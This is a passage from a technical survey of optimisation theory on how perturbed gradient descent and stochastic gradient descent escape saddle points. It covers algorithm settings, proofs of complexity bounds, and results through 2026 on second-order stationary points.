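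Like the hardness results for exact local minima, the proof relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a polynomial whose terms all have degree four is ever negative. If the polynomial is never negative, adding ‖x‖⁶ makes the origin the only fourth-order local minimum. If it is negative somewhere, every fourth-order local minimum of the sum has a negative value. Finding any fourth-order local minimum therefore shows whether the polynomial is ever negative. This is again a worst-case result. For the product of four weights, increasing all of them together is an obvious way to escape the saddle point.

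### Evidence from larger networks

Dauphin (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles surrounded by plateaus of high error slow the training of large networks more than poor local minima do. Rawal and DeWeese cite later experiments that lend this some support, in which researchers found stepwise loss curves in residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers as they varied the initial scale or a related setting.

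However, a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop does not prove that training was near a saddle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually but together produced a sharp transition. It also concludes that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

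The fast and slow examples differ in how the component of the iterate that leads out of the next saddle changes while gradient descent is still near the current one. It grows in phase retrieval and the matrix square root, barely moves in a deep product with small weights, and shrinks exponentially in the construction of Du and colleagues. Apparently no one has measured this component along the training path of a full-size network, or how the time spent on successive plateaus changes with the number of weights. Ordinary training curves are not enough to determine this for plain gradient descent, because practitioners usually train with minibatch noise and momentum, which can also change how long a plateau lasts.

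## Adding random perturbations to gradient descent

Du and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with perturbed gradient descent, which finds an approximate local minimum of any smooth function in about ℓΔ/ε² steps, times a power of log d. Plain gradient descent has the same bound, without the logarithmic factor, for finding a point with a small gradient, but that point may be a saddle.

### The algorithm

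The algorithm in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* needs the constants ℓ and ρ, the accuracy ε, an acceptable failure probability δ, and an upper bound Δ₀ on Δ. It first computes the logarithmic factor

χ = 3 · max{ln(dℓΔ₀/(cε²δ)), 4},

where c is a small absolute constant. Five settings follow from it.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| step size η | c/ℓ |
| gradient threshold G | √c · ε/χ² |
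| radius r of the random displacement | √c · ε/(χ²ℓ) |
| waiting time T | χℓ/(c²√(ρε)) |
| required decrease F | c√(ε³/ρ)/χ³ |

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. If the gradient norm is at most G and the last random displacement was more than T steps ago, store the current point as x̃ and move to a uniformly random point in the ball of radius r around x̃.
2. If the last displacement was exactly T steps ago and f is now less than F below f(x̃), stop and return x̃.
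3. Take an ordinary gradient step, x ← x − η∇f(x).

When the gradient is small, the iterate may be near a saddle or a minimum, and the algorithm uses the displacement to distinguish the two cases. Near a strict saddle with enough negative curvature, f almost always falls by at least F within T steps. If f falls by less than F in that time, the algorithm returns x̃, the point before the displacement, where the gradient is small.

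Sampling from the ball takes little computation even in high dimensions, and the algorithm never computes a Hessian. To sample a point, a program draws a Gaussian vector, scales it to length one, and multiplies it by r·U^(1/d), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

### The theorem

Suppose that f is ℓ-smooth and ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz and that ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an ε-second-order stationary point, and it stops within a number of steps of order

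(ℓΔ/ε²) · ln⁴(dℓΔ₀/(ε²δ)).

The theorem holds from any starting point, including an exact saddle, and does not require the saddles of f to be strict.

The fourth power of the logarithm comes from the values chosen for G, F and T. A step with gradient norm above G lowers f by at least ηG²/2 = c²ε²/(2χ⁴ℓ). If a perturbation does not end the run, f falls by at least F over the next T steps, an average of at least c³ε²/(χ⁴ℓ) per step. Since the total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the algorithm stops within about χ⁴ℓΔ/(c³ε²) steps.

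The algorithm always stops in time, and the gradient at the returned point is always small enough. Chance affects only the curvature condition, because a displacement can fail to reveal a saddle. The proof bounds the probability of this failure by dℓe^(−χ)/√(ρε) for each displacement. At most Δ/F displacements can lower f by the required amount, and χ is large enough to keep the sum of the failure probabilities below δ.

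### Why a small displacement is enough

In high dimensions, a random displacement can't be relied on to work by landing at a lower point. It often does so in two dimensions, but Arora and Khodak (2017) warn in *New Directions in Theoretical Machine Learning* that the number of directions to try could grow exponentially with d. For a quadratic saddle in 100 dimensions with one curvature of −1 and 99 curvatures of 1, a random direction lowers f only if its squared component along the negative-curvature axis exceeds the sum of the other 99 squared components, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶.

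Gradient descent still finds the descent direction, even though the displacement almost always raises f. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the first component by 1.1 and the others by 0.9. The first component of a typical displacement starts at about a tenth of the total length, but after 12 steps it exceeds the combined length of all the others.

To prove this for general functions, it is necessary to show that few points in the ball lead to a long delay. Jin and colleagues simplified the original proof in 2019, using a step size of 1/ℓ and slightly different settings. With χ again standing for a logarithmic factor, these are

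T = χℓ/√(ρε), F = √(ε³/ρ)/(50χ³) and r = ε/(400χ³ℓ).

Let x̃ be a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and the lowest Hessian eigenvalue is −γ, with γ ≥ √(ρε), and let e be a unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue. A point in the ball around x̃ is "stuck" if T steps of gradient descent from it lower f by less than F.

**A run that barely lowers f barely moves.** By the descent lemma, a step of length s lowers f by at least s²/(2η). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, t steps cover a distance of at most √t times the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. At every step up to step t, the iterate is therefore within

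√(2ηt(f(x₀) − f(xₜ)))

of its starting point x₀. For a stuck point, setting t = T and the decrease to F gives a distance of √(ε/ρ)/(5χ). Adding the radius r, which is much smaller, shows that the whole run stays within S = √(ε/ρ)/(4χ) of x̃. Over that distance the Hessian changes by at most ρS = √(ρε)/(4χ), so f is close to quadratic along the run.

**Two runs separate exponentially.** Start two runs in the ball at points that differ only along e, and let wₜ be the difference between them after t steps. If H is the Hessian at x̃, then

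wₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)wₜ − ηEₜwₜ,

where Eₜ is the error from treating the Hessian as constant. Without the error, w would grow by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step. If both runs stay within S of x̃, then ‖Eₜ‖ ≤ ρS, and by induction the accumulated error is at most 2ηρST = ½ of the error-free difference. Since (1 + a)^(1/a) ≥ 2 for 0 < a ≤ 1, the growth factor over T steps is at least 2^χ, so

‖w_T‖ ≥ ½ · 2^χ · ‖w₀‖.

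But two runs that both stay within S of x̃ are never more than 2S apart, so if both starting points are stuck, they must lie within h = 4S · 2^(−χ) of each other.

**The stuck points fill a thin slab.** Any line parallel to e meets the stuck region in a set of length at most h. The volume of the region is therefore at most h times the volume of a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius r, and its share of the d-dimensional ball is at most

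(h/r) · √(d/π) ≤ 256χ² · 2^(−χ) · ℓ√d/√(ρε).

The region can be curved, and *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* compares it to a thin pancake. The argument does not require knowing its shape. Enclosing it in a flat disk would be simpler, but the disk would have to be thicker, which would worsen the bound by a factor polynomial in d.

The factor √d appears because most points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to any given plane through its centre, so a slab of fixed thickness takes up a larger share of the volume as d grows. Increasing χ by one halves the thickness of the slab, which more than offsets the factor χ². If d grows a hundredfold, √d grows tenfold, and raising χ by about 3.3 offsets almost all of that growth. The running time therefore depends only on the logarithm of d.

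The displacement can raise f by at most εr + ℓr²/2, which is less than F/2, so the net decrease from any point that is not stuck is at least F/2. With a larger r, a smaller share of points would be stuck, but the displacement could raise f by more than the escape lowers it.

### Working through the numbers

If ℓ = ρ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the curvature threshold √(ρε) is 0.01. At a saddle with curvature −0.01, gradient descent with η = 1 multiplies the component along e by 1.01 per step. This component takes ln(10⁴)/ln(1.01), or about 930, steps to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Beyond a distance of 0.01 from the saddle, the negative curvature may have disappeared, because the Hessian can change by 0.01 over that distance.

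Ignoring constants and logarithms, the decrease in f is the curvature times the squared distance, 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, which matches √(ε³/ρ). If Δ = 1, the algorithm can make at most a million such escapes. Without the logarithm, each escape takes 1/(ηγ) = 100 steps, so a million escapes take 10⁸ steps, which is ℓΔ/ε². Including the logarithm, ln(10⁴) ≈ 9.2, raises the number of steps per escape from 100 to about 930.

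The algorithm may take a similar number of steps when it is away from saddles. By the descent lemma, at most 2ℓΔ/ε² = 2 × 10⁸ steps can have a gradient norm above ε. Because the two counts are similar, saddles do not change the 1/ε² rate.

The dimension affects only the starting size of the component along e, which is typically about r/√d. If d is a hundred times larger, the component starts ten times smaller and takes about 230 more steps to reach any given size.

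With the constants from the proof, the totals are much larger. Jin and colleagues' bound on the number of steps is 400χ⁴ℓΔ/ε². For Δ = 1, d = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, χ must be about 107 to make the failure probability small enough, which gives a bound of about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps. For d = 100, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁸. Multiplying the dimension by 10,000 raises the bound by only a third. However, the bound is too pessimistic to predict how long a real run will take.

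### Noise at every step

Jin and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm that does not monitor the gradient and adds noise at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(∇f(xₜ) + ξₜ).

Each ξₜ is a Gaussian vector with variance r²/d in every coordinate, so its typical length is r. Up to logarithmic factors, r is of order ε and η is of order 1/ℓ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the iterates include an ε-second-order stationary point within ℓΔ/ε² steps, up to a power of a logarithm. The noise need not be Gaussian, as long as large values are rare enough and its variance in every direction has a positive lower bound.

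The algorithm has only two settings, but it has no stopping rule, and a small gradient is not enough to tell whether an iterate is a saddle. Jin and colleagues suggest running it for twice as long, so that half the iterates are approximate local minima, and then returning a randomly chosen iterate. This succeeds with at least constant probability.

The simpler proof reduces the logarithmic factors only slightly. The bound on the probability that one displacement fails now contains √d instead of d, which halves the contribution of ln d to χ. When noise is added occasionally, the running time still contains the fourth power of the logarithm. When noise is added at every step, Jin and colleagues state a ninth power, but the settings they list for the proof multiply out to a fifteenth.

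In both versions, the noise is too weak for the method to search for a better minimum. Jin and colleagues compare their method with Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds noise to gradient descent to sample from a distribution with higher density where f is lower. The amount of noise is set by a temperature. Their method corresponds to a temperature proportional to 1/d, at which sampling from the whole distribution can take a number of steps exponential in d. But this noise is enough for the method to leave a strict saddle quickly.

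### Why every saddle now takes about the same time

On the function of Du and colleagues, a random start gives every coordinate a reasonable size only once, before the long shrinkage begins. Perturbations bring the coordinate that leads out of a saddle back to a size of about r/√d when the escape begins, no matter how much it shrank before.

The settings in Du and colleagues' simulations show how large the difference is. They used a displacement radius of e/100, a gradient threshold of γe/100 and a waiting time of one step, so their algorithm could add noise far more often than the theorem prescribes. With d = 10, L = 3, γ = 1 and η = 1/12, the gradient takes about 10 steps to fall below the threshold after the iterate arrives in the region of a new saddle. The displacement then makes the next coordinate about 0.009 in size. That coordinate grows by 17% per step, so it takes about 37 steps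 to reach the edge of the region at τ = e. Crossing the join takes at most 6 more.

Each saddle thus takes roughly 50 steps, and all ten take about 500. Plain gradient descent needs at least 1.6 million steps on the same function.

One displacement at the start of the run would not be enough. A coordinate that has not yet begun to grow halves at every step, so over 50 steps it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The displacement at the next saddle offsets this shrinkage. It may also change the coordinate's sign, but the function is symmetric, so the iterate just moves toward a different one of the 2ᵈ equally good minima.

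Perturbed gradient descent also draws its random point next to the saddle, so the proof only needs the slab's volume there. The set of starting points that lead into the slab could have a much larger volume, but the proof does not need to measure it.

### From d⁴ to log d

Ge and colleagues proved the first polynomial bound in 2015. Their algorithm adds a random vector of length one to the gradient at every step, whether the gradient is exact or a noisy estimate. They assume that f is bounded and satisfies their condition, under which approximate local minima lie close to true ones. For a small enough step size η, the iterate comes within about √η of a local minimum in about 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Escaping a saddle point takes up to about 1/η steps and lowers f by about η on average, so f falls by an average of about η² per step.

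Their notation hides the dependence on dimension, which turns out to be at least d⁴. Levy (2016), in *The Power of Normalization*, reduced it to d³ under the same assumptions by ignoring the length of the gradient. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ)/‖∇f(xₜ)‖,

with Gaussian noise of size about η in each coordinate once every 1/√η steps or so. Near a saddle the gradient is small and ordinary steps are short, but normalised steps always have length η. While the gradient norm is at most of order √η, each step multiplies the component along the escape direction by 1 plus a term of order √η. The escape therefore takes about 1/√η steps instead of 1/η, and the total falls from 1/η² to 1/η^(3/2).

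In both methods η must be below about 1/d², which turns these totals into d⁴ and d³. In Levy's proof, this limit arises because the noise affects all d coordinates, so each noisy step can raise f by about ½ℓdη² on average, while a step with a gradient norm of ℓ√η lowers it by about ℓη^(3/2). The decrease is safely larger than the increase only if √η is well below 1/d.

The 2017 algorithm keeps the length of the random displacement fixed as d grows, apart from logarithmic factors, so the resulting increase in f does not grow with d. The component along the escape direction then shrinks like 1/√d, but gradient descent amplifies it exponentially, so it makes up for the smaller starting value in about ln(d)/(2ηγ) extra steps.

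| Method | When it adds noise | Dependence on d | Factor for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (2015) | every step | at least d⁴ | 10¹² |
| Levy (2016) | at regular intervals | d³ | 10⁹ |
| *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) | when the gradient is small | ln⁴ d | about 2,300 |

The last column shows only how the bounds scale, since each has different constants. The comparison also assumes that ℓ, ρ and the other constants do not grow with d. Proving that some dependence on log d is unavoidable would require a lower bound.

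Normalised steps do not shrink near a minimum, so the iterate cannot converge to it exactly. Levy suggests switching to a standard convex method once the iterate is close.

### Finishing with plain gradient descent

One can also switch from perturbed gradient descent to a faster method near a minimum. At the 1/ε² rate, high accuracy takes many iterations, but many functions are strongly convex near their minima, meaning that all Hessian eigenvalues there are at least some α > 0. If these eigenvalues are also at most β, plain gradient descent with step size 1/β shrinks the error geometrically.

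*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* combines perturbed and plain gradient descent. The perturbed method runs first, at a fixed accuracy chosen so that it returns a point within a distance ζ of a local minimum. Plain gradient descent then takes only about (β/α)·ln(ζ/ε) more steps to come within ε of a minimum. The result also holds under a weaker condition that allows the minima to form a connected set.

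Low-rank matrix factorisation meets this weaker condition. The task is to find a d × k matrix U that minimises ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², where M has rank k and no negative eigenvalues. Rotating the columns of U does not change UUᵀ, so the minima are not isolated. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M. The first phase then takes on the order of kκ⁴ steps, times logarithmic factors, and the second takes κ·ln(1/ε), up to a constant inside the logarithm.

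These bounds hold even if the algorithm starts at U = 0, an exact saddle that plain gradient descent would never leave. This function has no single ℓ or ρ that is valid on the whole space, so the proof also shows that the iterates stay in a bounded region. The paper suggests that the factor κ⁴ may come from the general method of proof and that a specialised analysis could reduce it.

### Unknown constants and the risk of failure

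The algorithm needs ℓ, ρ, ε, δ and Δ₀ in advance, which is an obvious practical objection. The values of δ and Δ₀ matter little because they appear only inside the logarithm. The settings can also be wrong by constant factors without changing the form of the result. But large errors in ℓ and ρ are more serious. If the estimate of ℓ is far too low, the steps may be too long for the descent lemma to hold. If it is ten times too high, the bound on the number of steps is ten times larger.

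An overestimate of ρ is still valid, but it weakens the result, because the curvature condition becomes −√(ρ′ε), where ρ′ is the estimate. To recover the intended condition, a user has to divide ε by ρ′/ρ, which multiplies the bound by (ρ′/ρ)², or by 100 if the estimate is ten times too high. For a neural network ρ is usually unknown, so the noise level has to be tuned as well. Du and colleagues chose their noise level by hand, and it worked on their function.

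The guarantee is also only probabilistic. This is a minor drawback, since the failure probability δ can be made much smaller with only a modest increase in the bound. In the worked example, reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹² raises χ from about 107 to 143 and roughly triples the bound. If a displacement fails to move the algorithm away from a saddle, the algorithm returns a point with a small gradient, as plain gradient descent would. A user can then check the curvature there by estimating the lowest Hessian eigenvalue.

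A more serious limit is that random perturbations do not help at saddles with no negative curvature. For example, the origin of ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃w₄)² counts as an approximate local minimum. After a small displacement, f falls too slowly to pass the test, so the algorithm returns the origin. The theorem therefore largely does not apply to the long plateaus of deep networks with very small weights.

### Perturbed descent over a network

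*Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) studies functions of the form f₁ + … + f_m, where each of m computers has access to only one term and communicates only with its neighbours. Each computer keeps its own copy of x. At every step it averages its copy with those of its neighbours and takes a gradient step on its own term, with Gaussian noise added.

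Without the noise, this procedure is gradient descent on a single function of all m copies, namely the sum of the terms plus a penalty for disagreement. The earlier ideas about escaping saddles therefore apply to this function. However, the noise that helps the copies leave a saddle also drives them apart, which is a new difficulty.

Qin and colleagues proved that, with a fixed step size α, every copy comes within a distance of order √α of a local minimum of the original sum with high probability. They assume, among other things, that the gradients of any two terms differ by at most a fixed amount and that f is well behaved near its minima. The number of steps grows polynomially with the dimension, whereas without noise it grows exponentially in the worst case.

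## Whether the noise of stochastic gradients is enough

Perturbed gradient descent adds noise deliberately, but training on data is usually noisy already because the gradient is estimated from a sample of the data. This noise can replace the deliberate perturbations only if it pushes the iterate along a direction in which f decreases.

### The stochastic gradient model

In this model an algorithm cannot evaluate ∇f(x) itself. Each query draws a random sample θ and returns a stochastic gradient g(x; θ) that is correct on average and has bounded variance:

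E[g(x; θ)] = ∇f(x) and E‖g(x; θ) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ².

In machine learning, f is usually the average loss over a data set, θ selects one example, and g is the gradient of the loss on that example. Averaging g over a minibatch of m independent examples divides the variance by m and takes m queries. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with g in place of the gradient of f.

Noise slows even the search for a small gradient. For η ≤ 1/ℓ, the descent lemma becomes

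E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − ½η‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + ½ℓη²σ².

While the gradient norm exceeds ε, this guarantees an average decrease only if η is below ε²/(ℓσ²). At half that step size, f falls by at least ε⁴/(8ℓσ²) per step on average, so SGD needs up to 8ℓσ²Δ/ε⁴ queries to reach an ε-stationary point. With ℓ = Δ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 800 million queries, compared with 20,000 when the gradients are exact.

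### Noise along the escape direction

Consider a quadratic saddle with curvature −γ along a unit vector e. Let aₜ be the component of the iterate along e, measured from the saddle, and let zₜ be the component of the noise. Then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηγ)aₜ − ηzₜ.

If the zₜ are independent with variance s², they contribute a random amount to aₜ with variance

η²s² · ((1 + ηγ)²ᵗ − 1)/(2ηγ + η²γ²).

For small ηγ, this soon has the same effect as a random displacement of typical size s√(η/(2γ)) at the start. The component grows from about that size even if earlier saddles shrank it to almost nothing. But if s = 0, the component grows exactly as it does under plain gradient descent.

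In the running example, suppose SGD starts exactly at the saddle with η = 0.1. Gradient noise in the y-coordinate with standard deviation 0.01 typically carries |y| to 0.5 in about 60 steps. If the noise affects only x, y never leaves zero.

The exponential delay can survive noise in the same way. Let f be the function of Du and colleagues, add one more coordinate y, and take the sample losses

f(x) + ½(y − θ)², where θ has mean zero and variance σ².

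The stochastic gradients are unbiased and have variance σ², but all the noise is in y. The other coordinates follow the same path as under plain gradient descent, so SGD with the same step size still needs e^Ω(d) steps from a random start, however large σ is.

Noise can also fail by fading near the saddle. If the stochastic gradient is (1 + θ)∇f(x), with θ between −½ and ½ and mean zero, the noise only makes the step size random. In the calculation for two saddles in a row, the same inequalities hold with the sum of the step sizes in place of the number of steps. As long as no step size exceeds 1/(2L), that sum still grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ at each saddle. Noise can also vanish at the saddle of the two-weight network. If the target in ½(1 − xy)² is a random number θ with mean 1, the stochastic gradient is −(θ − xy)(y, x), which is zero at the origin for every θ.

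### Guarantees for SGD

The noise of stochastic gradients is enough if it has sufficient variance in every direction, because the proof of Ge and colleagues then works without their added noise. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, put the number of queries required at about ε⁻⁸ times a polynomial in d.

Sampling from a data set does not always produce such noise. With n examples, the differences between the individual gradients and their mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that typical sums of at least d terms satisfy their own version of the condition. A model with more parameters than training examples cannot satisfy it.

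Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, require noise only where it is useful. If v is a unit eigenvector for the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at x, their condition is

E⟨v, g(x; θ)⟩² ≥ μ

for some fixed μ > 0 and every x. They also assume that each sample's gradient is bounded. Under these conditions they analyse two algorithms:

- The first uses exact gradients, and takes a single stochastic step in place of the random displacement when the gradient is small. It needs about ε⁻² steps, but guarantees only that no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√ρ·ε^(2/5), a weaker condition than the usual one.
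- The second is SGD with a longer step at regular intervals, which amplifies the noise. It needs about ε⁻¹⁰ steps to reach a gradient norm of ε with no eigenvalue below −√ρ·ε, which is stricter than usual.

Neither bound contains d, but they grow like μ⁻² and μ⁻⁴. If noise of fixed total variance spreads evenly over all directions, μ is proportional to 1/d. As Jin and colleagues point out, the bound for SGD then grows like d⁴.

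Daneshmand and colleagues show that stochastic gradients do have the required component when one fits a linear classifier. The objective is f(x) = E φ(xᵀz), where z is a random data vector of length at most 1 and |φ″| ≤ c|φ′|. The sigmoid function satisfies this with c = 1. The stochastic gradient is φ′(xᵀz)z, and the Hessian is E[φ″(xᵀz)zzᵀ]. If v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ, then

γ = |E[φ″(xᵀz)(vᵀz)²]| ≤ c·E|φ′(xᵀz)vᵀz| ≤ c·√(E⟨v, g⟩²),

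so E⟨v, g⟩² is at least γ²/c², whatever the dimension. If the data lie in a subspace, the noise misses every direction perpendicular to it, but f is constant in those directions, so there is nothing to escape along them.

However, γ²/c² is of order ε^(4/5), rather than constant, at the weakest curvature the first algorithm has to detect. Using this value for μ raises the bound from about ε⁻² to about ε^(−3.6), which is still polynomial.

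The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Daneshmand and colleagues measured the noise at 30 random weight settings in networks of increasing width and depth on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For noise spread evenly over all directions, the variance along the direction of most negative curvature fell like 1/d, where d is the number of weights. Stochastic gradients scaled to the same length kept a substantial component in that direction at every width and depth. The experiment did not measure the noise at saddles that training had reached.

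Jin and colleagues avoid any condition on the direction of the noise by adding their own Gaussian noise to every stochastic gradient. They assume that large errors in the stochastic gradients are rare, and their method finds an approximate local minimum in about (ℓΔ/ε²)·N steps, where

N = 1 + min{σ²/ε² + ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)), σ²d/ε²}

and ℓ̃ is a Lipschitz constant for every sample's gradient. For small ε this gives ε⁻⁴, the same rate at which SGD finds a stationary point. If no such ℓ̃ exists, the rate is dε⁻⁴. The constant ℓ̃ matters because the proof compares two runs that use the same samples. When each sample's gradient is Lipschitz, the noise in the two runs nearly cancels while they are close together, so it does not hide their exponential separation.

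A minibatch of size m divides N − 1 by m. With all the constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring logarithms, the method takes about 10⁸ steps with single examples or 20,000 steps with minibatches of 10,000. Larger minibatches need fewer steps, and the gradients within each step can be computed in parallel, but the total number of gradients does not fall.

Fang and colleagues reduced the rate to about ε^(−3.5) by changing only the stopping rule of SGD. The step size η is of order ε^(3/2), larger than the ε² in the basic analysis. The algorithm checks whether the iterate leaves a ball of radius B, of order √ε, within K steps, where K is of order ε⁻². If it does, the count restarts from the new point; otherwise, the algorithm returns the average of the last K iterates.

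The average point has a small gradient because f is nearly quadratic inside the ball. The mean of the K stochastic gradients equals the net movement divided by ηK, which is at most B/(ηK). Averaging reduces the noise to about σ/√K, and the gradient at the average point differs from the average gradient by at most about ρB². All three bounds are of order ε. Each exit from the ball lowers f by about B²/(ηK), or ε^(3/2), so there are at most about ε^(−3/2) rounds of ε⁻² steps each.

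Fang and colleagues assume that the noise is "dispersive" to escape saddles without adding noise. A set is thin along a direction v if it contains no two points u and u + qv with q ≥ σ/(4√d). The noise is dispersive if, for every v, the stochastic gradient falls in any given set thin along v with probability at most ¼. One step then leaves the stuck region around a saddle with probability at least ¾.

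Gaussian noise of equal variance in all directions is dispersive. The noise from sampling a finite data set is not, because there are only finitely many stochastic gradients at each point, and for almost every v these form a thin set. For such cases, Fang and colleagues give a variant that adds Gaussian noise at regular intervals and has the same rate.

| Result | Condition on the stochastic gradients | Added noise | Queries, up to logarithms |
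|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | bounded noise | every step, unless the existing noise covers every direction | ε⁻⁸ times a polynomial in d |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | component along lowest-curvature direction | none | μ⁻⁴ε⁻¹⁰, for a stricter curvature target |
| Jin and colleagues | Lipschitz for each sample | every step | ε⁻⁴ |
| Jin and colleagues | not Lipschitz | every step | dε⁻⁴ |
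| Fang and colleagues | Lipschitz for each sample, bounded noise | none if dispersive, otherwise occasional | ε^(−3.5) |

### What second-order information can buy

Fang and colleagues left open whether SGD could beat ε^(−3.5). In *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved that no "zero-respecting" method can do so in general, even to find an ε-stationary point, if each query returns one stochastic gradient at one point from a fresh sample. This broad class contains methods that change a coordinate only after an earlier stochastic gradient was non-zero there. Fang and colleagues assume Lipschitz sample gradients and the lower bound does not, so it matches their exponent but not their exact setting.

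Stochastic Hessian-vector products lower the cost to ε⁻³. Estimating every gradient from scratch to accuracy ε takes about σ²/ε² samples at each of about ε⁻² steps, or ε⁻⁴ in total. Arjevani and colleagues instead update the previous estimate, using the identity

∇f(x) − ∇f(x′) = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x′ + t(x − x′))(x − x′) dt.

The algorithm approximates the integral by averaging stochastic Hessian-vector products along the segment, each computed with a fresh sample. The errors accumulate, so at each step the algorithm makes a fresh estimate with probability b. Since each step has length of order ε, the expected number of samples per step is about b/ε² for fresh estimates plus 1/b for updates. Setting b = ε makes both terms of order 1/ε, so ε⁻² steps require on the order of ε⁻³ samples in total.

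Unbiased estimates of third or higher derivatives, with bounded variance, cannot improve this exponent. On the hard functions, an algorithm must pass through a chain of about Δ/ε stages, and even with these estimates it must average about σ²/ε² samples to find each next stage through the noise. With exact derivatives, however, each extra order lowers the exponent.

Gradients alone also suffice for ε⁻³ if an algorithm can evaluate the same sample at two points, because the difference between the two gradients has little noise when the points are close. Arjevani and colleagues show that ε⁻³ is a lower bound in this case too.

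Separating the gradient tolerance ε from the curvature tolerance γ makes it clearer how much computation is needed to avoid saddles. The target is then a point where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −γ. Arjevani and colleagues proved an upper bound of order ε⁻³ + ε⁻²γ⁻² + γ⁻⁵ on the number of oracle queries, up to logarithms, and a lower bound of order ε⁻³ + γ⁻⁵. The γ⁻⁵ term comes from escaping negative curvature. Following a direction of curvature −γ lowers f by about γ³/ρ², so the algorithm may need about γ⁻³ escapes, and detecting each direction through noise takes about γ⁻² Hessian-vector products.

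For the usual target, where γ is of order √ε, the curvature term is only ε^(−2.5), so avoiding saddles does not change the ε⁻³ rate. The upper and lower bounds differed only when γ was between about ε^(2/3) and ε^(1/2).

### Fresh samples and reused samples

Two papers from 2026 settle the exponents, which depend on whether an algorithm may use a sample more than once. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work for both.

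In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues closed the gap for queries that each draw a new sample and return either its gradient or one Hessian-vector product at a single point (*Second-Order Stationarity with Common Random Losses*). The gradient and the Hessian-vector product must come from the same random loss function, which rules out some artificial noise that Arjevani and colleagues allowed in their lower bound. The optimal number of queries is of order ε⁻³ + γ⁻⁵, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for every randomised algorithm, even if each query returns the value, gradient and full Hessian together, but the hard functions used to prove it need a dimension that grows polynomially with 1/ε and 1/γ.

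To remove the mixed term ε⁻²γ⁻², Wu and colleagues give each negative curvature step a random sign. The steps then partly cancel, like those of a random walk, so the computation needed to track the gradient depends on the sum of their squared lengths. This sum is at most about Δ/γ on average. Tracking the gradient to accuracy ε takes 1/ε² times the sum, or ε⁻²γ⁻¹, which never exceeds ε⁻³ + γ⁻³.

*Matching Complexity for Second-Order Stationary Point with Sample Reuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) allows an algorithm to save samples and evaluate them again at any point. Each query returns either a gradient or a complete Hessian. The paper also assumes that every sample loss has a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, that the noise in both is bounded, and that ∇f is bounded. Under these assumptions, the optimal total number of queries is of order ε⁻³ + γ⁻³, again up to logarithms and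 for sufficiently high dimension.

Reusing samples lowers the curvature part because the algorithm does not have to estimate the Hessian from scratch at every escape. It evaluates the same sample at two nearby points and uses the difference to update its estimate. The error of this update is proportional to the distance between the points. The squared lengths of the curvature steps again add up to about Δ/γ, and tracking the Hessian to accuracy γ multiplies this by γ⁻², giving γ⁻³. The gradient part stays at ε⁻³ even with unlimited reuse, and the algorithm that attains the bound evaluates each sample only twice.

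| Result | One query returns | Bound | γ = ε^(1/2) | γ = ε^(3/5) | γ = ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjevani and colleagues, upper bound | gradient or Hessian-vector product, fresh sample | ε⁻³ + ε⁻²γ⁻² + γ⁻⁵ | ε⁻³ | ε^(−3.2) | ε⁻⁵ |
| Wu and colleagues, matching bounds | gradient or Hessian-vector product, fresh sample | ε⁻³ + γ⁻⁵ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Chen and colleagues, matching bounds | gradient or full Hessian, reusable sample | ε⁻³ + γ⁻³ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |

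Reusing samples greatly reduces the number of queries only when the curvature target is strict. For ε = γ = 0.01, the bound is about 10¹⁰ with fresh samples and 10⁶ with reused ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the bound for reused samples treats a full Hessian as one query, even though it can take up to d times as much computation as a Hessian-vector product. Chen and colleagues give separate bounds of about ε⁻³ + ε⁻²γ⁻¹ gradients and ε⁻² + ε⁻¹γ⁻² + γ⁻³ Hessians. The best trade-off between gradients and Hessians is still unknown.

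### High-probability guarantees

The algorithms in the two 2026 papers succeed with probability at least 2/3. In *Negative Curvature Methods with High-Probability Complexity Guarantees for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (March 2026), Berahas, Bollapragada and Dong proved stronger guarantees for a method that alternates gradient and negative curvature steps. The method uses noisy function values, gradients and Hessians. The derivative estimates may be biased, and need to meet a fixed accuracy only with probability above ½. The method chooses the sign of a negative curvature step by comparing noisy function values on both sides of the current point.

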